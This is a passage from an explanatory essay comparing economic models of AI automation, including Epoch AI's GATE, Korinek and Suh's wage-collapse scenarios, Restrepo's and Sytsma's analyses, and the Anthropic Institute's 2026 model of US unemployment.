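where R is yearly research spending and θ is a constant that *GATE* sets so that growth starts at 70 percent a year. With these defaults, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 percent, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 20 percent, because ideas get harder to find. Λ starts at 1 and shrinks to zero as S approaches a ceiling of 10,000. Chip efficiency follows the same kind of equation, but it slows less as it improves. It starts growing at 27.5 percent a year and can reach 100,000 times its 2025 level.

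Chips wear out at 30 percent a year, and adding them quickly is expensive because chip factories take about two years to build. If x is the number of chips added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the cost, as a multiple of the ordinary price of that stock, is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8

In GATE, expanding the stock of chips by a tenth within a year costs 1.3 times the ordinary price of the new chips. Doubling the stock costs ten times the ordinary price, and tripling it costs 39 times. Doubling the stock of ordinary capital in a year would cost only 1.5 times its normal price. The adjustment costs for chips are the main limit on growth in the model's early years.

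### From computing power to automated tasks

AI companies use effective compute either to train new models or to run existing ones. More computing at run time lets a model reason for longer, and GATE treats this as equivalent to as much as 300 times more training. Let C be the compute in the largest training run multiplied by this factor. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, is then

- 0.1 if C is below about 10^30.5 calculations
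- 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C − 30.5) / 6 if C is between 10^30.5 and 10^36.5
- 1 if C is above 10^36.5

Each tenfold increase in C above the threshold therefore automates another 15 percent of all tasks. The largest training run at the start of 2025 puts C at about 1/200 of the threshold, so AI systems only slightly better than those of 2025 automate no additional tasks.

The 10^36.5 figure comes from a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who reasoned from the human brain and from evolution. GATE lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. If software has reached its default ceiling and chips still cost what they did in 2025, a year-long training run that automates everything would need about $1 trillion of chips at the default value, $300 million at the low end and $30,000 trillion at the high end. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so this one input can make full automation trivially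 cheap or unaffordable.

Even when AI can do a task, automating it at scale requires enough computing power. Matching one human worker takes 10^15 calculations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The computing power initially available for running AI could replace 10 trillion workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

### From tasks to output

World output is

Y = A × N^0.65 × K^0.35

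where K is ordinary capital and N is effective labour. A is total factor productivity, which GATE holds constant, so AI never speeds up science outside computing. Effective labour combines the work done on every task by people and by AI, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks are complements.

The table shows how far output can rise above the starting level, at which AI does 10 percent of tasks. The figures are calculated with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks and ordinary capital that grows in step with output. The last two columns use the lowest elasticity that GATE recommends.

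| Tasks automated | Elasticity 0.6, workers move | Elasticity 0.6, workers cannot move | Elasticity 0.17, workers move | Elasticity 0.17, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 16 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 264 | 29 | 14 | 1.6 |

As in DICE, a single planner makes all the decisions, which in GATE include how much to invest in each kind of capital and research. The planner uses Weitzman's formula for wellbeing, with η set to 1.45, and discounts future wellbeing by 5 percent a year. That rate comes from studies of how governments discount money, and such rates usually already allow for people getting richer. GATE applies it to wellbeing itself, which makes its planner more impatient than those studies imply, though the planner still invests enormous sums.

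### Simulated investment and growth

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the default planner puts about 25 trillion dollars into AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. The model's estimate of actual spending on computing is about 200 billion. The larger investment is worthwhile in the model because AI would take over work for which people now earn some 50 trillion dollars a year, so if full automation is coming anyway, reaching it a few years sooner is worth a great deal.

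In GATE, growth exceeds 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it has automated 50 to 70 percent. The default run gives 23 percent growth for 2027. The hosts of Empiricrafting's podcast episode about the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, reacted to this figure with disbelief, and Potlogea and Ho themselves consider it extremely unlikely. The announcement of *GATE* gave a broader range for growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent, with most tasks automatable within two decades even under conservative assumptions about research.

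Growth reaches 20 percent a year at 30 percent automation only if automation is fast. In the table, going from 10 to 30 percent automation can raise output by a factor of about 1.9. If this takes three years, growth averages 24 percent a year, but if it takes twenty, it averages 3 percent. Automation is fast in the default run largely because the planner spends a quarter of world output on it. The growth figures are therefore only as credible as the investment figures, and actual AI investment in 2025 was far below the model's 25 trillion dollars.

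### Frictions that slow growth

GATE has three optional frictions. The first prevents workers whose tasks AI takes over from moving to other tasks. The second, the R&D wedge, makes the planner undervalue research because AI companies capture only part of its benefits. The third lets the planner doubt that AI will ever automate everything.

The planner knows how much computing power full automation needs, but not whether automation will stop before all tasks are automated. Suppose the planner gives a 50 percent chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it stops at 80 percent and a 20 percent chance that it never stops. Once automation passes half of all tasks, the planner rules out the first possibility and raises the chances of the other two to 60 and 40 percent.

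Potlogea and Ho set the wedge at 10, so that a dollar of research spending counts as 10 cents, and found that investment in 2025 barely changed. The small exponent on research spending helps explain this, since cutting effective spending to a tenth slows progress by only 28 percent. Adding a 50 percent chance that automation stops at 30 percent of tasks reduced investment from 24 to about 15 percent of output. With all three frictions, growth was 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia during the last century. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

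They conclude that bottlenecks matter less than they had expected and that current investment may be too low, but admit they cannot identify exactly why their planner invests so much more than real companies do. The announcement attributes part of the gap to the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without extra equipment such as robots. A gap this large is at least as much evidence against the model's calibration as against investors' judgement. Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more bottlenecks would amount to forcing the model to give a desired answer, but the same concern applies to the choice of defaults.

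### Criticism from both sides

Epoch AI published two outside reviews of GATE. Ben Golub, an economist, praised the treatment of chips and software but doubted the fixed elasticity between tasks. In his view, AI that now helps experienced workers may later supervise or replace them, and allowing for this could change the model's qualitative results. He also noted that new tasks may appear as AI takes over old ones, a possibility GATE excludes.

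Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the model's projections were far too slow. He objected that its assumptions effectively ignore AI much better than people, which might speed up research or find new ways to make chips. Users can set all inputs to their 95th percentile values at once, a combination that should be much rarer than one in twenty if the inputs are independent. He found even this scenario much less aggressive than what he considered most likely.

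GATE makes a software explosion unlikely because software progress in the model depends on research spending, not on how capable AI is. With the default exponents, raising the annual growth rate of research spending by 1 percentage point raises the sustained growth rate of software efficiency by only about 0.44 points. Potlogea and Ho say that a software explosion of the usual kind cannot happen in the model, since efficiency could rise a hundredfold in a year only if the whole economy also grew at absurd rates.

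GATE's developers acknowledge many limits. They kept productivity constant partly because letting AI raise it would often make growth run to infinity, which their method cannot handle, and they accept that this may make their estimates too low. The model also omits two constraints that could make its estimates too high, shortages of training data and delays in moving data between chips. According to research cited in *GATE*, these delays could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 calculations. Full automation requires a run of about 10^30 even if software reaches its default ceiling, so the delays could stop automation before it is complete. In its documentation, Epoch AI leaves a more realistic treatment of productivity to future versions and describes the results as conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future.

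### GATE and DICE compared

| Part | DICE | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Physical process | Emissions build up and warm the planet | Investment builds up effective compute |
| Effect on output | Warming lowers it | Automation raises it |
| Feedback | Lower output means fewer emissions, which dampens warming | Higher output pays for more AI, which speeds up automation |
| Productivity | Rises on a fixed path | Constant |
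| Labour | Follows a fixed path | People follow a fixed path, and AI adds to them |
| Limit on speed | Emissions cuts cannot rise by more than 12 percentage points in five years | Chips cost more the faster the stock grows |
| Decision maker | One planner who foresees everything | One planner who foresees everything, unless the user adds doubt |

GATE and DICE are built alike, but results in DICE stay close together. In GATE, almost all growth comes from AI, and the results can differ by orders of magnitude.

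GATE limits how large the economy can grow, though the limit is implausibly high. With the default ceilings on software and usable computing power, AI could supply the equivalent of at most about 2 × 10^18 workers at the hardest tasks, or several hundred million for every human worker. Once AI labour stops growing, economic growth fades.

### What cannot go wrong in GATE

GATE has no equivalent of the damage function in DICE. The closest thing is a limit on heat, which reduces usable computing power to Q / (1 + Q/M), where Q is the computing power of all chips and M is the limit. More chips always add some usable power, and their heat does no other harm in the model. Golub pointed out that AI research may do harm through loss of control of weapons, biological hazards and political instability. Since companies don't bear these harms, he thought that slowing AI down might benefit society. GATE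 leaves these harms out, so its planner has no reason to slow AI down to avoid them.

In GATE, unemployment matters only because it slows growth. In the version where workers cannot move to other tasks, those whose tasks are automated lose their jobs permanently. But AI does their old work and the planner considers only the average household's consumption, so the model does not show anyone losing a home or cutting spending as a result. It also has no wages or interest rates, and no banks or debts that could fail.

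A wave of AI investment cannot end in a crash either, because when the planner has doubts about automation, the most optimistic possibility always turns out to be true. The planner can invest too little, but can never build data centres for an automated economy that fails to arrive. The R&D wedge also leads to too little investment, because the planner underestimates how productive research will be.

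GATE also avoids abrupt changes by design. *GATE* advises users to keep three inputs within set ranges "to ensure smoothness", since a narrower gap between the first and last automated tasks can make automation jump. Epoch AI suggests that users who get a strange result change the inputs slightly. If the result then changes a lot, the solver may have made an error, but a real threshold in the model would also cause a large change.

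The planner's utility function would weigh large losses heavily if the model contained any. With η at 1.45, a 13 percent chance of losing 99 percent of consumption would offset an 87 percent chance of unlimited consumption. Users can make output fall by shrinking the population or making capital depreciate faster, but neither change is related to AI.

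## Korinek and Suh's scenarios: when wages collapse

GATE calculates output but not wages, while Korinek and Suh (2024) calculate both in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise as long as the economy needs scarce human work, but they can collapse before machines have taken over every task.

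### Tasks ranked by complexity

Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs. By this measure, walking over rough ground is far more complex than adding up a spreadsheet, although people do it without thinking. An automation index marks the most complex task machines can do and grows at a constant yearly rate, g, as computing power has.

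Φ is the share of tasks below the index. Capital and people are equally good at those tasks, and only people can do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks are complements.

As in GATE, the list of tasks never changes. Korinek and Suh answer the objection that new tasks may appear by arguing that new jobs only recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of defining a goal, drafting a text, reading the reply and judging it. This argument holds only if a machine that can do each small task can also do them in combination.

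### Why wages rise and then fall

With one unit of labour and K units of capital, output is

Y = A / (Φ² / K + (1 − Φ)²)

where A is the general level of technology, and the wage is Y² × (1 − Φ)² / A. These formulas hold while K is larger than Φ / (1 − Φ). The table sets A to 1.

| Tasks automated | Output, K = 10 | Wage, K = 10 | Output, K = 100 | Wage, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
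| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 21.6 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 55.2 | 30.5 |
| 95% | 11 | 1 | 86.8 | 18.8 |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 101 | 1 |

Automation affects wages in two ways. It puts plentiful capital to work on more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes labor less scarce. Wages rise at first because the first effect is stronger, then fall as the second overtakes it. With 10 units of capital, wages peak when machines do about 70 percent of tasks, and with 100 units they peak at about 90 percent.

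When K is at or below Φ / (1 − Φ), there is too little human-only work to occupy everyone. Some people then do tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns A, the same as a unit of capital. With 10 units of capital, this happens at 91 percent automation. At 70 percent automation, where wages peak, a worker earns about 18 times as much as the capital that does the same amount of work.

Wages fall more steeply when complementarity is stronger. Korinek and Suh also simulate an economy with 10 units of capital and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. Wages seem to grow exponentially until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before machines do 91 percent.

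### The tail of the task distribution

The table holds capital fixed, but automation raises the return on capital, so people invest more, and the additional capital raises wages. Wages keep rising only if capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. The speed of automation depends on how many very complex tasks there are.

In one version of the model, complexity has no upper limit, and the number of tasks falls as a power of their complexity, with exponent λ. A small λ gives a thick tail, with many extremely complex tasks. This tail describes the distribution of tasks, not the probability of an outcome. In this version, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a constant fraction, λ × g, every year and never reaches zero.

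In the other version, task complexity has a maximum because the human brain has finite computing power. The index passes that maximum at a finite date, after which machines can perform every task. Wages then fall to A, however much people have saved.

For the unbounded version, Korinek and Suh derive the condition that separates rising from falling wages. In the long run, capital can grow at the rate

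G = (A − δ − d) / η

where δ is impatience and η is risk aversion, as in the earlier models, and d is the rate at which capital wears out. If σ is the elasticity between tasks, there are three cases:

- If λ × g is at most (1 − σ) × G, wages grow at λ × g / (1 − σ), and the labour share settles at a constant level.
- If λ × g is between (1 − σ) × G and G, wages grow at (G − λ × g) / σ.
- If λ × g is above G, wages fall to A and stay there.

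Wages rise forever if capital accumulates faster than human-only work disappears. A thicker tail has the same effect as a slower index, because only the product λ × g matters. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, Korinek and Suh state the condition as automation that "proceeds sufficiently slowly".

Their parameter values put G at 18 percent a year and the other threshold at 9 percent. If human-only tasks shrink by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent. Faster automation is better for workers up to 9 percent, where wages grow by 18 percent, and worse after that. At 15 percent wages grow by 6 percent, and above 18 percent they collapse. In the middle case the labour share goes to zero even though wages rise. (The published statement says it goes to one, but the proof gives zero.)

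The thresholds depend heavily on A, which Korinek and Suh set at 0.5, meaning that a fully automated economy produces 50 cents a year from each dollar of capital. If A were 0.2, the thresholds would be 1.5 and 3 percent, and much slower automation would be enough to make wages collapse.

A second condition applies at any given moment. Wages rise if the capital stock grows faster than the growth rate of Φ multiplied by a factor, which at an elasticity of 0.5 is

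Φ / (1 − Φ) + 2 − K × (1 − Φ) / Φ

If machines take over about 2 percent of all tasks each year, capital has to grow by only 1.9 percent a year to keep wages level at the model's starting point, where Φ is 0.61 and K is 4.6. The required growth rate rises to 19 percent at 90 percent automation with 20 units of capital, and to 39 percent at 95 percent automation with 40 units. The first term of the factor goes to infinity as the last human tasks disappear, so no rate of saving can keep wages level all the way to full automation.

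### The four scenarios

Korinek and Suh took their dates for AGI from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in May 2023 that it might arrive within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. They simulated four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year without end | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
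| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Grows 18% a year after the wage collapse | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Take-off comes earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail remains | Grows in line with wages after the recovery | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

In these simulations the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a 64 percent drop, while output grows at 18 percent a year. The collapse reverses only in the fourth scenario, where capital eventually catches up with the first wave of automation and labour becomes scarce again because the long tail of difficult tasks still needs people.

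The aggressive scenario's timing already looks wrong. If the scenario had begun when the paper appeared in March 2024, machines could have done half of the remaining tasks by September 2026, and output would have risen by at least 31 percent even without new investment. At an ordinary growth rate of 3 percent a year, world output would rise about 8 percent over the same period. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, call AI's economic effects so far disappointing beyond narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. This is evidence against the early date, but it does not bear on whether the list of human tasks is finite.

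### Land, research and limits on automation

Extensions of the model can reverse its results in either direction. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, accumulating more capital eventually stops being worthwhile. When Korinek and Suh gave such a factor a 10 percent share of output in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about 10 years. After 25 years labour was no longer scarcer than capital, even though some tasks always remained for humans.

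If machines do research, output instead reaches infinity in finite time, as in some of the growth models above. Wages do too, because even their lower bound, A, rises without limit. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter but did not combine them, so the model leaves open whether wages after full automation would be very low or very high.

A government could also slow automation. If it kept the decline in human-only tasks to 9 percent a year, wages would grow at the maximum rate of 18 percent. In the baseline AGI scenario, this limit would start to restrict automation in year 14. It would reduce output only slightly at first, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of the output that full automation could have produced.

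If each worker can handle tasks only up to some level of complexity, automation overtakes the least skilled first. A shrinking group of the most skilled workers may see their pay rise without limit, while everyone else's falls to the return on capital.

### What is smooth and what is not

In this model, everyone who wants a job has one, whatever the wage. Workers move between tasks instantly and at no cost, and so does capital in the main version. A single household earns both the wages and the returns on capital, so a wage collapse leaves no one poor. Trammell and Korinek also assume full employment in their review. They defend the assumption for a world like that of the past century, but warn that widespread unemployment may matter if wages fall a lot.

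Korinek and Suh relax one of these assumptions. If a wave of automation needs special capital that the economy has yet to build, such as AI chips, wages fall as the chips replace workers. Wages rise again once people have left the affected tasks, because more chips then only make the remaining human work more valuable.

In the model, wages do not change smoothly with automation. If capital adjusted instantly to automation, the wage would be about 800 times its starting level at 99 percent automation, but about a third of its starting level at 100 percent. By contrast, the long-run growth rate of output is 18 percent whether human tasks run out or quickly become very rare.

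We cannot tell from past wages which of the two cases an economy is in. Today's wage depends on how much capital there is and how many tasks machines already do, not on the tasks beyond the automation index. Two economies with the same history of automation and saving will therefore have the same history of wages, even if one is about to run out of human tasks and the other never will. Fast wage growth does not rule out a collapse, because faster automation raises wages more quickly before the turning point.

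The future can affect the present only through saving, because a household that expects full automation invests earlier. Korinek and Suh's comparison of the baseline AGI scenario with the slowed version suggests that this effect is weak. Output and wages are roughly the same in both until year 14, after which wages collapse in the baseline and grow exponentially in the slowed version.

The labour share falls before wages do. In the table with 10 units of capital, it drops from 91 percent of output at half automation to 65 percent at the wage peak. But the labour share can also fall toward zero while wages rise forever, so a falling share is not decisive evidence that wages will collapse. Better evidence would come from measuring how many tasks machines still cannot do and how much more computing power those tasks need.

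### When workers are paid what their computing power would cost

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production and logistics might be bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality might be supplementary. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

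Output then becomes A × (Q + H), plus the value of any supplementary work that only people do. A is now the output from one unit of computing power, Q is the economy's computing power, and H is the computing power that would be needed to replace the workers who do other work. Each of these other workers earns A times the computing power needed to replace them in their most demanding task. People who do only supplementary work earn less than A times the computing power needed to replace them, since otherwise it would be worth using a machine instead.

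Labour's share of income cannot exceed H/(H + Q), where H is the computing power needed to replace all workers and Q is the computing power available. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 calculations a second for one brain and 10^21 for all existing computers. Even at the low estimate, eight billion brains have 8,000 times the computing power of all computers, so the limit is still almost 100 percent. If computers had 100 times the computing power of all brains, labour could receive at most 1 percent of income.

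Unlike Korinek and Suh, Restrepo concludes that total wages end up no lower than they were before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and carry on as before, so the wider economy has to offer them at least as much. But his starting economy has no computing power or other capital, so workers receive all of its output. Korinek and Suh's model gives the same result when wages are compared with that starting point, since the wage in the table is 1 with no automation and never falls below 1.

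Restrepo's argument fails in Korinek and Suh's simulations because their economy already uses machines before wages collapse. Each worker begins with 4.6 units of capital and produces 2.1 units of output with it. After full automation, capital rents for 0.5 per unit, so renting the same machines would cost 2.3, more than the worker and the machines produce together. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if workers need other scarce resources, although he expects AGI to make many of them more plentiful. Korinek and Suh's comparison is more relevant to workers in an economy that already depends on machines.

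The path of wages also depends on what limits automation. If computing power is the limit, firms automate work gradually, and Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout, although some skills lose ground for a time. If algorithms are the limit, machines take over each kind of work as soon as they can do it. Wages for a skill then drop suddenly when its last task is automated, because workers lose the premium they earned when only they could do it. The second case is closer to Korinek and Suh's model, in which the automation index rises at a preset pace.

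### A world of tools and a world of agents

Sytsma's 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI helps people produce and do research but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do both without people, and firms can create more AI workers by buying more computing power. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045 with varying inputs.

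Output grows by 2.0 percent a year on average in Tool World, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. In Agent World the median is 4.6 percent, and a long upper tail raises the average to 5.8 percent. That tail includes runs where Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude richer than Tool World, though Tool World does slightly better in about 2 percent of runs. The most influential input is the number of AI workers that a unit of computing power can support. Sytsma has no direct evidence for this number and varies it a thousandfold, so the spread of results reflects the ranges he chose. He also assumes that each AI worker is at least as productive as a person, which rules out some of the weaker outcomes, and that AI is safe and the transition is frictionless.

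In all three studies, output can grow much faster once machines replace people, but how much faster differs. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth comes from how much people save, while Restrepo assumes a growth rate for computing power. Even if AI also does science, output in his model grows at a steady multiple of that rate and does not explode.

Sytsma sets aside job displacement and the distribution of income, but his equations imply changes in wages. In Tool World, workers keep 65 percent of output, and wages rise by about 1.4 percent a year. In Agent World, people and AI agents are perfect substitutes, so workers share that 65 percent with the agents. If agents did nine times as much work as people while capital and technology stayed the same, output would rise 4.5-fold and wages would fall by 55 percent. Capital and technology would have to raise productivity 2.2-fold to restore the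 old wage. The report's growth figures alone are not enough to determine whether they would do so in time.

Growiec and colleagues expect the labour share to fall steeply once AI can do all essential tasks. They write that whether unemployment also rises depends partly on whether people are willing to work for any wage.

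## The Anthropic Institute's scenarios: displaced workers who must find new jobs

In Korinek and Suh's model, people whose tasks machines take over start on other tasks at once. In the model that Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues published in September 2026, displaced workers may first spend months or years unemployed. The Anthropic Institute, which published it, is part of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Korinek also co-wrote the scenarios of collapsing wages, and Jones co-wrote the weak-links model.

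Anthropic has a commercial interest in what people believe about AI and the economy. The authors say the views are their own, and they published every equation and an online version of the model with inputs anyone can change. The model covers the United States up to the start of 2030.

### Two groups of workers and five inputs

Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. Knowledge workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) hold 62.4 percent of jobs, and AI can speed up or take over their tasks. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI cannot do the work of everyone else, from electricians to cleaners. Both groups earn the same wage before AI arrives.

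Five inputs describe AI, and the three scenarios give them different values.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI when it can do the task | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time, in logarithms | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI's work in which it replaces the worker | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
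| New human tasks per task automated | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

A gain of 0.45 lowers the cost of doing a task by 36 percent, and a gain of 0.80 lowers it by 55 percent. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work in which AI takes part. That share is 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and reaches 4, 12 or 30 percent by 2030, depending on the scenario. In the extreme scenario, it grows 21-fold in three and a half years.

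The starting values are based on data, but the values for 2030 are assumptions. The 14 percent comes from the share of working time that people spend on tasks for which Claude is already used significantly, with assistance counted at half. The 10 percent comes from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues reduced that figure because such firms use AI for only a few of their tasks.

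In the substantial scenario, the gain in total factor productivity is roughly

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or 3.2 percent, where 0.6 is labour's share of income. This is Hulten's theorem again, the rule behind Acemoglu's estimate, and the exact solution is 2.9 percent. Output rises by much more, 8.3 percent, because firms need machines and computers for the tasks they automate. The capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI, which adds more than 5 points to output.

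### How capital supply decides the average wage

Workers and owners of capital share the productivity gain according to a simple rule. To a first approximation,

0.6 × (rise in the wage) + 0.4 × (rise in the rental price of capital) = gain in productivity

If the rental price of capital stayed the same, the whole gain would go to wages, which would rise by about 5.5 percent in the substantial scenario. But automation makes firms compete for capital, which raises its rental price by 4.6 percent in this scenario, so wages rise by only 1.9 percent.

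The rental price rises less if people supply more capital in response. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent higher rental price leads people to supply 3 percent more capital. They also ran the model with other values of this elasticity.

| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
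| 3 | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

All figures compare 2030 with the same economy without AI. GDP rises in every row, but the average wage falls when the elasticity is 1. If everyone finds work, the model's equations imply that the average wage rises only when the elasticity is above roughly 1.7 in the substantial scenario and 2 in the extreme one. These thresholds are not far below 3, and the evidence for 3 is thin. An elasticity of 3 is half of an estimate of how strongly household wealth responds to returns in the long run, and more than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues chose it because much of the new capital would be computers, which firms can finance around the world and install in a year or two.

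An early draft lacked this effect. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which hosts the online version, several economists who read the draft pointed out that AI may raise the returns to capital, and several noted that the wages of the two groups may diverge. Both effects were then added. Whether wages could fall at all therefore depended partly on the equations, not only on the inputs.

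### Losing a job and finding another

As AI takes over tasks, firms want fewer knowledge workers. A low enough wage would keep all of them employed, but wages fall slowly. In the main scenarios, half the gap between the actual wage and that lower one remains after a year. Meanwhile, firms employ only as many people as are worth paying the current wage. They cut the surplus by not replacing people who quit and, if that isn't enough, by laying people off.

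In normal times, 0.63 percent of knowledge workers quit each month. In the substantial scenario, knowledge jobs disappear at an average of about 0.1 percent a month, so firms can shrink by not replacing workers who quit. In the extreme scenario, the average is about 0.5 percent, which is still below the normal quit rate, but firms resort to layoffs because most of the decline comes after 2027 and workers quit less often when their prospects are poor.

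Unemployed knowledge workers look for jobs both inside and outside knowledge work, but in normal times their search outside it is only 17 percent as effective. Korinek and colleagues derived this figure from a US household survey covering 2010 to 2019. Among workers who found a new job, 19 percent of knowledge workers moved out of knowledge work and 11 percent of other workers moved into it. The odds of switching were therefore 0.23 and 0.12, respectively. Multiplying them cancels out the difference in how fast each group hires, and the square root of the product is 0.17.

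The modest scenario keeps this value, while the substantial scenario lowers it to 0.08 and the extreme scenario to 0.04. Managers and professionals cross over less often than sales and office workers, and fitting the model to managers and professionals alone gives 0.09, which gives some support for 0.08. The only support for 0.04 is the argument that crossing must be harder when a large part of a group tries it at once.

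Employers outside knowledge work also take time to advertise the new jobs they want to fill. Each month they post a tenth of the missing jobs in the modest scenario, a quarter in the substantial one and half in the extreme one. The extreme scenario combines the hardest search for workers with the fastest job posting, and the fast posting keeps unemployment lower than it would otherwise be.

### The results for 2030

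| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Knowledge workers' wage, relative to no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage, relative to no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
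| Knowledge jobs, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI by 2030 and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*. For comparison, annual US unemployment peaked at just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

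How fast wages adjust determines whether knowledge workers lose mainly pay or mainly jobs. If their wage adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, it would fall by 42 percent and only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If 90 percent of the adjustment still remained after a year, their wage would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed and the overall unemployment rate would be 15.2 percent. The average wage stays above its path without AI in all of these runs, so slow wage adjustment changes the sign of the wage effect only for knowledge workers.

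The evidence on how fast wages adjust is mixed. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which supports the slow case, but the pay of new hires moves almost one for one with productivity. Korinek and colleagues chose the middle value because they expect the shock to be large, visible and permanent, and wages have fallen in such episodes before.

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because labour receives 45 percent of an economy that is a third larger, which equals about 60 percent of the original economy. Capital income is 81 percent higher. A yearly transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare together, would restore knowledge workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20 percent ahead.

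In the three scenarios, AI is more disruptive when it is more capable, but the two need not go together. Korinek and colleagues briefly describe a case in which AI is as capable as in the substantial scenario and the capital elasticity is 1. The automation share, lack of new tasks and difficulty of job search are the same as in the extreme scenario. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, while total labour income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP, or about 7 percent of what workers would have earned. Compensating knowledge workers would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP, compared with about a third in the extreme scenario. This case is worse for workers as a whole than any of the three scenarios, although every input lies within the ranges that Korinek and colleagues consider.

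### Doubts about the extreme scenario

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent, according to Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*. In Anthropic's model, overall unemployment reaches that range only under the extreme settings, with a maximum of 15.2 percent.

Some of the outside economists thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Benjamin Moll, who commented on the draft, wrote an essay with Alex Imas that dismissed forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) lists the conditions that Moll thinks such growth would require. AI would have to spread far faster than earlier technologies and start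 improving itself through automated research. People would have to keep buying whatever it makes cheap, total demand would have to keep up with output, and there could be no major cyber incident that destroyed trust.

Setting AI use at 60 percent builds the first of these into the model, and the equations leave out any shortage of demand. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the institute, told NPR that he expects the technology to improve very fast but to spread more slowly than people think. That would mean high values in the first row of the input table and low values in the second, and the model multiplies the two. If AI could affect half of all tasks but people used it only 20 percent of the time, it would take part in 10 percent of the economy's work, less than in the substantial scenario.

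### Where the model keeps change smooth

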